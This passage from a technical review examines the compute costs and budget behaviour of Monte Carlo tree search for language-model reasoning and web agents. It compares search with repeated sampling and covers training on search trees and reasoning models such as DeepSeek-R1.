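With 30 simulations, five children, one verdict per node and rollouts of four steps, the search makes 30 · 5 · 2 · 5 = 1,500 model calls. A ReAct agent that finishes the task in six actions makes six. Without rollouts, the search would make 300 calls, and asking for 20 verdicts per node would raise that to 3,150. A world model that predicts each outcome adds one call per child, so the factor 1 + e, where e is the number of verdicts per node, becomes 2 + e. An agent that runs a new search before every real action, as in EXACT, repeats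 all these calls each time.

These totals are upper limits, because some rollouts end early and some searches stop at the first success. Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 simulations as typical for mathematics and 16 to 64 for code. The mathematics range works out to between 160 and 1,280 calls per problem, with five children per simulation, one verdict per child and no rollouts.

Calls also differ in length. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes how such a search sends the language model a separate request for every reasoning step. Each request contains the whole path so far. If each web page takes 2,000 tokens, the prompt at a node four pages deep has about 8,000, even if the model writes an action of only 50. Much of this input is repeated, since sibling nodes share a path. Li recommends caching the model's internal results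 for shared beginnings, and storing the children and outcomes of nodes already explored. Li also suggests that in the Game of 24, where a program can easily list every move, listing them all may take less computation than having a model propose some.

Even with the same number of calls, search is usually slower than independent attempts, which can all run at once. A simulation normally has to wait for the previous backup, because the updated statistics determine which path it follows.

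Some papers report computation in simulations and others in output tokens, total tokens or seconds, which makes their results hard to compare. Wei and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting computation.

### Too few tokens to finish an answer

*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested DPTS, a Monte Carlo tree search, on very small budgets. DPTS builds a solution step by step, with four children per node and at most 16 steps. The table shows how often it completed at least one answer, right or wrong, on the 500 competition problems in Math500.

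| Model | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 29.4% | 52.2% | 66.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama-8B | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |

With the smaller model, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5% over the same range. The larger budget helped because more searches finished. The share of finished searches with a correct answer fell from about 80% at 3,000 tokens to 64% at 10,000, presumably because the problems that needed the larger budget were harder. On GSM8K, whose solutions are shorter, the larger model completed an answer on 67.4% of problems with 3,000 tokens and on 99.2% with 10,000.

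Mahila and colleagues call this a cold start and attribute it to value estimates that are unreliable until the search has run enough rollouts. A simpler explanation may be that the search divides its tokens among several partial solutions, and a small budget runs out before any of them is complete.

### When a larger search does worse

Accuracy can also fall once the budget is large. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues examined the AlphaZero-style search that Feng and colleagues developed for language models. This search selects actions with PUCT, uses a trained value network instead of rollouts, and commits to one step of the solution at a time, favouring the child with the most visits. The policy model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned for each task. The table compares this search with ReSCALE, Ugadiarov and colleagues' version, which uses the same models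 but chooses actions differently.

| Budget | GSM8K tokens | AlphaZero-style | ReSCALE | Game of 24 tokens | AlphaZero-style | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search used more than twice as many tokens at the large budget as at the medium one, and its accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.6%. Sampling 32 complete solutions and keeping the one with the highest value did about as well (53.4%) with 3,500 tokens. On the Game of 24, the drop was 1.4 points, close to the variation between settings. Both searches stayed far ahead of the 32 samples (54.1%) on that task.

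Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in the search trees behind wrong answers, visits were concentrated on a few actions. Larger budgets made this worse. Because the search favours the most-visited step, it passed over alternatives it had hardly examined. A high visit count doesn't prove that a step is good, because if the value network overrates a step, it may well overrate the steps that follow too, which keeps the average unjustifiably high.

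The larger budgets also allowed wider and deeper trees, so the number of simulations may not be the only cause. Each figure in the table is an average over several width and depth settings, and results vary between them. The best small setting of the AlphaZero-style search reached 58.8% on GSM8K with at most 2,000 tokens, slightly above ReSCALE's average at the large budget. Picking the best setting after seeing the results overstates how well the small search performs, but tuning it may still help as much as giving it eight times the tokens.

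### Eight actions and 24 simulations

ReSCALE replaces PUCT at the root with Sequential Halving, which is designed to make one good choice after a fixed number of trials. After each round, the search discards the lower-scoring half of the remaining actions. With eight candidate actions and 24 simulations, it takes log₂ 8 = 3 rounds to get down to one action, so each round gets eight simulations.

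| Round | Actions left | Simulations for each | Visits to each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The last two actions have seven visits each, so we can't choose between them by visit count. Every candidate also gets at least one trial, which PUCT doesn't guarantee.

If the policy model proposes more than eight actions, Gumbel sampling picks eight of them to search. For each action, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds the logarithm of the action's prior, then keeps the eight actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing actions without replacement with probabilities proportional to their priors, so the search usually includes likely actions and sometimes includes unlikely ones. For example, an action with a prior of 0.1 ranks above one with a prior of 0.6 one time in seven, since 0.1 / (0.1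 + 0.6) = 1/7.

Once simulations have run, the score also includes the action's value v:

score = g + ln p + (50 + N_max) · v

N_max, the visit count of the most-visited action, is 1 after the first round, so a lead of 0.1 in value adds 5.1 to the score. The difference between priors of 0.6 and 0.1 adds only 1.8. The priors and the random numbers therefore mainly determine which actions enter the search, and the values determine which of them survive.

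Sequential Halving eliminates four of the eight actions after simulating each one once, so one bad estimate can rule out the right action. In theory, UCT would eventually return to that action, but Sequential Halving never does.

Below the root, the search keeps every child and sends each simulation to the one whose share of visits is furthest below the share implied by its prior and value.

Ugadiarov and colleagues tested each change by removing them one at a time on GSM8K, with 50 simulations, up to 24 children per node and a maximum depth of 16. The full method scored 60.1%. Restoring PUCT in place of Sequential Halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. Because the search size was the same each time, these results are better evidence than the main table that the selection rule causes much of the problem.

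### Adapting to the tokens that are left

Most searches treat the budget only as a point at which to stop. They may spend their last tokens opening branches that they have no hope of finishing. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, introduce BG-MCTS, for budget-guided, which keeps track of the share of the budget that remains:

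ρ = 1 − tokens used / token budget

The search multiplies its exploration bonus by ρ, so it explores less as the tokens run out. It also adds (1 − ρ) · depth / typical answer depth to the score of every node that has no final answer yet, which increasingly favours deep nodes. Like AB-MCTS, it can give a node another child at any time. It favours doing so more when the existing children's scores disagree, but this preference also weakens as ρ shrinks.

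With a budget of 20,000 tokens, ρ is 0.1 once the search has used 18,000. The exploration bonus is then a tenth of its normal size, and a node halfway to the typical answer depth gains 0.45 on a scale where the evaluator's scores run from 0 to 1. By this point the search is mostly completing branches it has already started.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH500, another name for Math500. The budget counts output tokens.

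| Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.328 | 0.537 | 0.597 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.619 | 0.657 | 0.659 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.632 | 0.664 | 0.702 |
| BG-MCTS | 0.662 | 0.699 | 0.711 |

The beam search figures come from a single run, while the others are averages of three. Writing one solution without any search scored 0.493, well above beam search with 10,000 tokens. Beam search also had unfavourable settings. It kept five partial solutions and sampled ten continuations of each, or 50 new steps per level. If a step takes 50 tokens, 10,000 tokens are enough for only four levels, and many solutions need more. A narrower beam would probably have done much better, so the large gap is weak evidence against beam search in general.

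Ordinary MCTS is a fairer comparison, and BG-MCTS beat it by 4 to 5 points at every budget. This lead depends somewhat on the settings. When Miyamoto and colleagues moderately varied the three constants in BG-MCTS, its accuracy at 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.664 to 0.709 in single runs. More tokens didn't always help. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 0.465 at 20,000 tokens to 0.443 at 30,000.

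With Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 20,000 tokens, stopping the search as soon as an answer scored above 0.9 reduced average use to 12,940 tokens but lowered accuracy from 0.465 to 0.396. The evaluator gave many nodes a score close to 1, so a high score was a poor reason to stop.

### Saving tokens on similar branches

A search can also save tokens by not exploring the same idea several times. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from the same points in GSM8K solutions and measured the cosine similarity of their representations, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Most pairs scored above 0.95. More similar continuations tended to reach fewer different final answers.

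The UAA method checks how much the proposed next steps differ before the search expands them. Suppose the policy model proposes four steps. If they are varied, the search continues as usual and gives each step four children, for 16 new nodes. If they are much alike, UAA keeps the two with the highest scores and gives each two children, for four new nodes.

The table shows some results for searches that used the model's own confidence as the score. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens per problem.

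| Model and benchmark | MCTS | MCTS with UAA | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 90.1%, 8,220 | 90.5%, 5,430 | 89.2%, 3,120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 61.4%, 21,650 | 61.4%, 11,020 | 57.0%, 11,900 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 88.0%, 134,470 | 89.0%, 14,120 | 86.7%, 10,050 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 26.7%, 62,770 | 23.3%, 43,530 | 33.3%, 33,610 |

UAA reduced the tokens used by MCTS by 31% to 90% across all the tests, while accuracy changed by −3 to +4 points. The 90% saving came with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, where plain MCTS was unusually wasteful, using 13 times as many tokens as beam search for about one more point of accuracy. On AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, beam search was more accurate than MCTS and used about half the tokens.

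Huang and colleagues support the method with a theoretical argument that, when the proposed steps are alike, a few samples are enough to estimate how uncertain the model still is about its final answer. The argument relies on an assumption about how smoothly the outcome depends on the steps' wording. The estimate measures the model's uncertainty, not whether its answer is correct. If all four proposals contain the same mistake, they will look alike, and UAA will reduce the number of chances to avoid it.

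A cruder use of similarity can end a search before it uses up its budget. Mahila and colleagues also tested SSDP, which merges sibling steps whose similarity exceeds 0.75 and permanently discards the unexplored branches of the one it removes. SSDP reached answers quickly, completing one on 68.8% of the Math500 problems with Llama-3B and 3,000 tokens, more than twice as many as DPTS. But it used about 2,000 tokens on average whether it had 3,000 or 10,000. On GSM8K with the same model and 3,000 tokens, it ran out of nodes to explore on 1,308 of the 1,319 problems, and its accuracy stayed at around 24% however large the budget was.

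Mahila and colleagues suggest that a small model's representations lie closer together, so a fixed threshold merges steps with different meanings. UAA is less prone to this problem because it sets its threshold relative to the other steps in the search and always keeps at least two candidates.

### Repeated sampling at equal cost

The simplest use of a larger budget is to write additional complete solutions and keep the best one. Miyamoto and colleagues compared this repeated sampling with tree search at equal numbers of output tokens, using the same evaluator to pick the final answer. With 10,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 11 complete answers to each of the hardest MATH500 problems. At that rate, 3,000 tokens would be enough for about three complete answers, whereas DPTS completed none within that budget on most MATH500 problems.

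With a budget of 10,000 tokens, repeated sampling beat ordinary MCTS by 1 to 6 points on all three models tested. At 30,000, it still led with the two smaller models, but MCTS led by 2.5 points with Qwen3-32B. AB-MCTS, which had done well in programming when it had test results and up to 512 calls, trailed repeated sampling by 8 to 12 points with Llama-3.1-8B. BG-MCTS ranged from 0.7 points below repeated sampling to 4.3 points above it. The comparison used only 134 problems, so most of these differences are small relative to the likely error. The token budgets also exclude input tokens, which favours the search methods because they reread earlier steps for each new one.

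In a further test on 120 physics questions, even ordinary MCTS averaged 23.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 14.7% for repeated sampling. But no suitable evaluator existed for physics, so the search judged each partial solution by completing it five times and checking the results against the reference answer. Repeated sampling had no such help, and a search in actual use would have no reference answer to check against.

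Two methods can make the same number of attempts but use different numbers of tokens. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* compares the best of three search simulations with the best of three one-shot answers on 100 problems. The search succeeded on 82 problems and the one-shot method on 78, but the search used 64,584 tokens on average. A variant that searches on some problems and reuses the best example it finds on the rest used 19,595 tokens and earned almost the same reward.

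In the broadest comparison, search methods used far more tokens than simpler methods and were still often less accurate. Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tested four methods on up to eleven tasks. The simpler methods were chain of thought, which writes one step-by-step solution, and self-consistency, which writes five and takes a majority vote. The search methods were Tree of Thoughts, with beam search, and RAP, with up to ten rollouts. The table gives accuracy and tokens generated with Llama-3.1-8B.

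| Method | Blocksworld | Game of 24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3.5%, 32,000 | 6.0%, 8,000 | 79.8%, 19,000 |
| Self-consistency | 4.5%, 170,000 | 6.0%, 40,000 | 86.7%, 240,000 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 13.9%, 1.1 million | 1.0%, 36 million | 60.0%, 4.4 million |
| RAP | 46.8%, 490,000 | 1.0%, 15 million | 87.3%, 9.9 million |

On GSM8K, RAP used about 41 times as many tokens as self-consistency and scored 0.6 points higher. With that many tokens, self-consistency could have taken about 200 samples instead of five. Tree of Thoughts did worse than a single written solution, despite using 230 times as many tokens.

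Blocksworld is the clear exception. RAP scored ten times as high as self-consistency there and used about three times as many tokens. This fits the original experiments, where the task's rewards already guided the search well.

Larger models did not generally make Tree of Thoughts competitive. On ProntoQA, a set of logical deduction problems, GPT-4o scored 32.8% with it and 91.8% with chain of thought. On Blocksworld, Llama-3.1-405B scored 19.9% with it and 52.1% with self-consistency. Parashar and colleagues found that Tree of Thoughts could help on short problems but fell behind chain of thought as problems required more steps. They suspect that the model's errors in choosing each step accumulate. On the Game of 24, however, Llama-3.1-405B scored 69% with Tree of Thoughts and 6% with self-consistency. That task has many combinations to try, but most can be ruled out quickly by looking at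 the remaining numbers.

These results are stronger evidence against static scores than against Monte Carlo tree search. Tree of Thoughts used static scores, and so did the beam searches that Yu and colleagues found fell behind repeated sampling. RAP was the only one of these methods that used accumulated statistics, and Parashar and colleagues ran it only on the smallest model.

### Budgets for agents that act

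Most of these experiments used mathematics problems, and none involved an agent acting on a website or a computer. Ugadiarov and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy on GSM8K and the Game of 24, and the results for DPTS and SSDP come entirely from mathematics. Huang and colleagues tested UAA on Blocksworld, but only with beam search. UAA gained 5.4 points with each of two models, but the percentages fit a set of only 37 problems, in which case each gain would be two problems. Huang and colleagues leave planning for agents to future work.

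The 90-hour runs by Toledo and colleagues overfit, which suggests that acting agents can also get worse with a larger budget. But errors in the scores caused that overfitting, and no one has reported whether visits also became concentrated on a few branches, so Sequential Halving might not have helped.

The comparison with repeated sampling could change in either direction. An agent's tree search has to restore a machine or a website whenever it switches branches, while independent attempts need only a clean start. With the same number of tokens, tree search would therefore often take longer and put more load on the environment.

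An agent's environment can provide information that a mathematics problem doesn't. On HotpotQA, LATS used such feedback to outperform ReAct, even though ReAct made five times as many separate attempts.

The savings methods would need changes on a live site too. UAA assumes that similar wording leads to similar results, which is reasonable for steps in a calculation. On a website, "delete draft" and "delete account" are worded similarly but have very different consequences. BG-MCTS pushes unfinished branches towards an answer when tokens run low. In an online shop, that would mean pressing the buy button because the token budget is nearly gone, so an agent on a live site would need to exclude final actions from that rule.

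## Training on search trees, and models that search in their own reasoning

An agent usually discards its search tree after acting and starts the next task from scratch. Developers can instead keep the trees from practice tasks and train the language model on them, so it later needs less searching or none. A more radical option is to train the model to explore and backtrack within its own reasoning, without an outside program building a tree.

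### What a finished tree can teach

After three simulations, the shopping search had average returns of 0.35 for product A, 0.75 for B and 0.2 for C. The only successful purchase was in the branch under B. Developers can turn this tree into several kinds of training data.

The simplest training data is the successful trajectory alone, in which the agent types the query, opens B and buys it. Fine-tuning on such trajectories, known as imitation learning, makes the model more likely to write the same actions in similar situations. But these trajectories include no wrong pages, so they don't train the model to leave one.

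The average returns can also be used to train an evaluator, which learns to predict 0.35 from A's page and 0.75 from B's. Wei and colleagues note that tree search can thus label individual steps without human annotators. But errors in the search carry over into the labels. Half of each average in this tree comes from the evaluator's own first score, so training on these averages would partly teach the evaluator to reproduce those scores.

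Preference training needs only the order of two siblings' values. A and B follow the same results page, so the pair "B is better than A" isolates the effect of one choice. Training then raises the probability of opening B relative to opening A. With only two visits each, however, the order may be due to chance.

A whole traversal also includes the mistakes. For example, the agent opens page A, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens page B and buys the item. The model can learn from this when to give up on a page, but the text is much longer and mostly describes failed actions.

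Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model using rewards for its own attempts, can use the values directly. In their work on visit counts, Zhang and colleagues subtract a task's average final reward from each action's value. In the shopping example, the average is 0.33 if we count only the real returns, so opening B gets 0.67 and opening A or C gets −0.33. Training makes actions with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely.

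In their experiments, only part of the benefit of a better search carried over into the trained model. Using the learned counts in both training and the final search beat ordinary counts by 4.96 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 4.37 with Qwen3-4B. Most of this gain came from the final search, and better exploration during training added only about 1.2 and 1.7 points, respectively.

### Teaching GPT-4o to backtrack

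Yu and colleagues compared imitation with training on traversals of the search tree, which they call exploratory learning. They ran their full tree search, with reflections and the debate evaluator, on the 234 classified-ads tasks in VisualWebArena. For imitation, they used the executed actions from 65 trajectories that the search rated as likely successes.

Exploratory learning turned each trajectory's trees into one long sequence. The program replayed each search until it first reached the best action, and recorded the pages, actions, backtracking steps and estimated values. Each training action includes the value estimate, so the model learns to evaluate a page before moving on. Many of the sequences were very long, and dropping those with more than 20 actions left 35 sequences.

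The table compares the resulting models. Each could take up to 20 steps. They received pages as text because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not yet accept images for GPT-4o. The table gives token use as a multiple of the tokens used by an untrained agent limited to five steps.

| GPT-4o | Tokens | Tasks it trained on | Unseen tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 2.4× | – | – | 22.2% |
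| Untrained, with tree search | 9.6× | – | – | 32.1% |
| Imitation, 65 trajectories | 2.5× | 80.0% | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Exploratory learning, 35 traversals | 3.6× | 80.0% | 18.6% | 27.8% |

The last column includes the training tasks, which helps explain why imitation appears to come almost level with the search at about a quarter of the tokens. The percentages imply that the imitation model solved 52 of its 65 training tasks but only 21 of the other 169, while the exploratory model solved 28 of 35 and 37 of 199. Imitation leads exploratory learning overall because it had more training tasks to repeat. The claim that exploratory learning recovers 87% of the search's performance also counts training tasks, so it is weak evidence of performance on new ones.

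Exploratory learning did better on unseen tasks, but the two models' test sets differed. The exploratory-learning model's 199 tasks include the 30 whose traversals were too long to use. The search had rated those 30 as likely successes, so they may be easier than the rest and may account for some of the model's 16 extra successes.

Yu and colleagues also tested both models on the 169 tasks that neither had trained on. When allowed more actions, both beat untrained GPT-4o, and the model trained with exploratory learning gained more from the extra actions. This is better evidence that the model learned something general about exploring. On the full set of tasks, untrained GPT-4o scored 22.2% whether it was limited to 5 steps or 20.

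One run shows the new behaviour. The model searched the site for a coffee maker with a touch screen, and the top result was a sofa. It concluded that the search function was unreliable, went back without instruction from an outside program, and used the category filters instead.

### Growing the trees in a world model

Yu and colleagues could explore freely because they hosted the website themselves. In *WebSynthesis*, Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025) searched without visiting the website, using a world model to predict each next page. The world model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on pages from WebArena. A policy model proposed at least three actions per expansion, GPT-4 scored the predicted results, and the search used a UCT rule to choose where to continue.

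The program stored each predicted page under its web address and reused it whenever another branch reached the same address. This keeps the imagined site consistent and saves computation. It could also introduce errors, since the same address can show an empty shopping basket in one branch and a full one in another.

When a tree was finished, GPT-4 removed near-duplicate actions, such as searches for a bus stop near "CMU" and near "Carnegie Mellon University". The program then extracted two kinds of trajectory. A "valuable" trajectory leads from the root to a node whose value exceeds a threshold. A "rollback" trajectory begins with a failed action, returns to the previous page and continues along the better branch. It includes a short explanation by GPT-4 of why the first action failed. A rollback trajectory is short because, unlike ExACT's traversals, it contains only one mistake and its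 correction.

The policy model, also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, first trained on 15,000 examples of reading web pages, learning to describe a page, explain what a button does and predict what an action would change. It then trained on about 4,000 of these trajectories. Given one attempt at each of 134 WebArena tasks, it solved 20, while OS-Genesis, a model trained on 7,400 trajectories from real pages, solved 15. With three attempts per task, it solved 27 and OS-Genesis solved 25.

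Gao and colleagues also gave the warm-up to the competing models, and the lead disappeared.

| Source of the trajectories | Number | Success without warm-up | Success with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek, from web tutorials | 20,000 | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| OS-Genesis, from real pages | 7,400 | 11.2% | 14.9% |
| WebSynthesis, from search in a world model | about 4,000 | 9.7% | 14.9% |

The imagined trees were therefore about as useful as real exploration, with roughly half as many trajectories. The world model had also learned from the test sites, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works on unfamiliar sites.

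Without the warm-up, a model trained only on rollback trajectories solved 2 of the 134 tasks, one fewer than the untrained model. Gao and colleagues explain that it became too cautious and kept going back. A model trained only on valuable trajectories solved 8 tasks, and one trained on both kinds solved 13. These numbers are small, but they support the idea behind exploratory learning that recovery is worth teaching, as long as the model also sees how to finish.

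### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

ExACT and WebSynthesis each report a single round of searching and training. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use the term self-improvement only for a repeated process in which each round produces better training material for the next. In AlphaZero, for example, search found better moves than the network did alone, the network learned from the results, and the better network made the next search stronger.

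The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to reproduce this loop while developing its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the attempt failed. The developers prompted the model to mark the steps of its answers so that a search could branch between them. They then used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model, to search for answers to a set of training questions. They trained both the policy and the value model on the answers found, and repeated the process.

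The developers give two main reasons why the approach failed to scale up. First, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, whereas chess has a limited number of legal moves. They capped how far each node could extend, but this could leave the search stuck with a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, they found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps, and the training loop stalled without one that steadily improved.

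DeepSeek's developers write that tree search can improve answers at inference, when the finished model is in use, if a trained value model guides it. They also write that their failures don't prove the approach unworkable. They abandoned only repeated training on the model's own searches.

The method they used instead, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs neither a tree nor a value model. For each question, the model writes 16 complete answers, and a program checks the final results. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training shifts the model towards the correct ones. Because the score covers the whole answer, nobody has to divide the answer into steps or judge each step.

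With this method, the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer during training. The model more often checked its work, wrote "wait" and tried another approach, although the developers had not given it examples of doing this.

Progress in reinforcement learning from checkable answers is known to slow after thousands of training steps. *DeepSearch* (2025) attributes this to sampled answers that keep missing important lines of reasoning, and uses Monte Carlo tree search during training to find them. Each node covers 256 tokens, so an answer of 16,384 tokens can be up to 64 nodes deep. Longer nodes made the tree narrower and less likely to include a correct solution.

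Tree-based training seems to have only a limited benefit over simpler training so far. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSearch as evidence that it can yield only modest gains over methods like GRPO, and cite another comparison in which the two performed about equally. They have a motive to stress this weakness, since their own method is meant to fix it, but their account agrees with DeepSeek's experience.

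### Searching within one output

A reasoning model can backtrack by writing more text. For example, it may write that a calculation looks wrong, return to an earlier equation and continue differently. The failed attempt stays in its context, so the next attempt can take into account why it failed. UCT gives later simulations only visit counts and average values, unless the designer adds written reflections, as in LATS.

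R1 also searches more on harder problems. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy questions and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved GPT-4o's result. On the 2024 AIME, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek attributes this to independent answers not building on one another.

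Reasoning models weaken much of the earlier case for tree search, which rested on models that could not correct themselves. Search allowed models like GPT-3.5 or LLaMA to backtrack, which reasoning models can already do to some extent. An outer search also needs many separate model calls and a program to coordinate them, as *TSLM* points out.

Agents can now keep a single run going for a very long time. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the model finished the three-dimensional puzzle game using 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at standard prices. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to the same model, reports that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one agent thread. Repeating such a run 30 times in an outer search would be very expensive, so the search would have to branch within the run,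 and few systems can efficiently save and restore everything such an agent has acted on.

Long runs can also fail. The programmer Ronacher let Astra decide how to organise a large programming project, including its own notes and subagents. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had produced a lot of code but, in his judgement, nothing of value. These are single runs that people chose to write about, so they show that long runs can succeed or fail, but not how often each happens.

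Reasoning models also get stuck on a smaller scale, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its model can become trapped in a wrong line of argument. The model solved 79.8% of the AIME problems with one attempt and 86.7% with a majority vote, while at least one of 64 separate attempts was correct for 90.0% of them. The paper therefore suggests that voting or Monte Carlo tree search can complement long reasoning, but it gives a figure only for voting. Because voting needs no tree, this result supports making several attempts but not using UCT.

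Current models differ in how readily they abandon a bad idea. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent must find answers in a large document collection. Both models sometimes guessed an answer and then searched for evidence. In cases where GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to drop a guess when it found no support and return to the original clues. Claude Opus 4.7 often kept running searches based on the same weak guess, which the paper calls premature branch commitment.

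UCT's exploration bonus is meant to prevent this, but a better model may be the easier fix here, since GPT-5.5 succeeded without a search tree.

### What reasoning cannot find out

Unlike a mathematics problem, a task on a website doesn't come with all the information needed to solve it. An agent can't work out by thinking alone whether a shop has the right size in stock or what an unlabelled button does. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer thinking reorganises what the agent already knows, while another action can bring new information.

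An experiment on 62 WebArena tasks compared three ways of using more tokens with Gemma 3 12B, which succeeded on about 24% of the tasks when it reasoned briefly before each action. Telling the agent to check again whenever it declared a task finished raised its success rate to at least 28%. When it thought longer before each action, the rate levelled off at around 26%. Sampling several actions per step and taking a vote helped least, although it used the most tokens.

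The gap between 26% and 28% is about one task, so the experiment is less convincing than the argument. The agents' behavior is more informative. When asked to check again, the agent changed its action about 25% of the time. In one case it noticed that it had found an address but had not changed it as the task required. When asked to think longer, it changed its action 15% of the time, mostly by reordering subtasks. Too many checks confused the agent and sometimes made it replace a right answer with a wrong one.

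ExACT includes a similar comparison on the classified-ads tasks. The reasoning model o1-mini solved 23.9% of them and GPT-4o-mini solved 20.9%, a difference of seven tasks, though o1-mini generated about 20 times as many tokens. Both models are old and small, and today's reasoning models are far better at using a browser.

These results support letting agents act more, but not necessarily through tree search. Shen and colleagues then trained Gemma with reinforcement learning, gradually increasing the permitted length of a run. The agent learned to start new searches and backtrack on complex tasks, and to take short paths on simple ones. It could gather new information by pressing the back button itself, without an outside program.

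Unlike a single run, an outer search can restore a saved state exactly, including files or orders that a back button would not undo, and can compare branches using returns instead of the model's own impression of its progress. Both advantages are large in a sandbox with reliable tests but mostly disappear on a live website.

### The missing tests on current models

The best recent evidence for outer search on websites is PLAN-MCTS, in which Zhang and colleagues searched over subplans with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and beat beam search by 5.3 points. On two of the sites, the success rate kept improving with a larger budget, while a search over single actions used more tokens and gained almost nothing. But they don't report how GPT-5-mini does in a single run with the same prompts and tools, so it's unclear how much any of these searches added to the model's own reasoning.

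Agent Alpha, also using GPT-5-mini, did beat the best of three complete attempts, but only with maximum backup. The two agents differed in other ways besides the search.

Results with newer models come mostly from program-writing tasks, where every attempt gets a measured score. ERA, which doesn't use average returns, usually beat independent attempts. The UCT agent in FML-bench did worse than greedy and best-first search. These results give little support to UCT in particular, though they don't suggest that reasoning models have made all outer search pointless.

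Very few tests from 2026 directly address whether current agents still need an outer search, and none appears to cover the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues' study of visit counts dates from November 2026, but its largest model has only 7 billion parameters. A proper test would compare one long run, several fresh attempts and a tree search, giving a model such as GPT-6 Astra the same total number of tokens for each, in a sandbox that can restore earlier states. For now, the main evidence that current agents no longer need an outer search is how well they perform without one.
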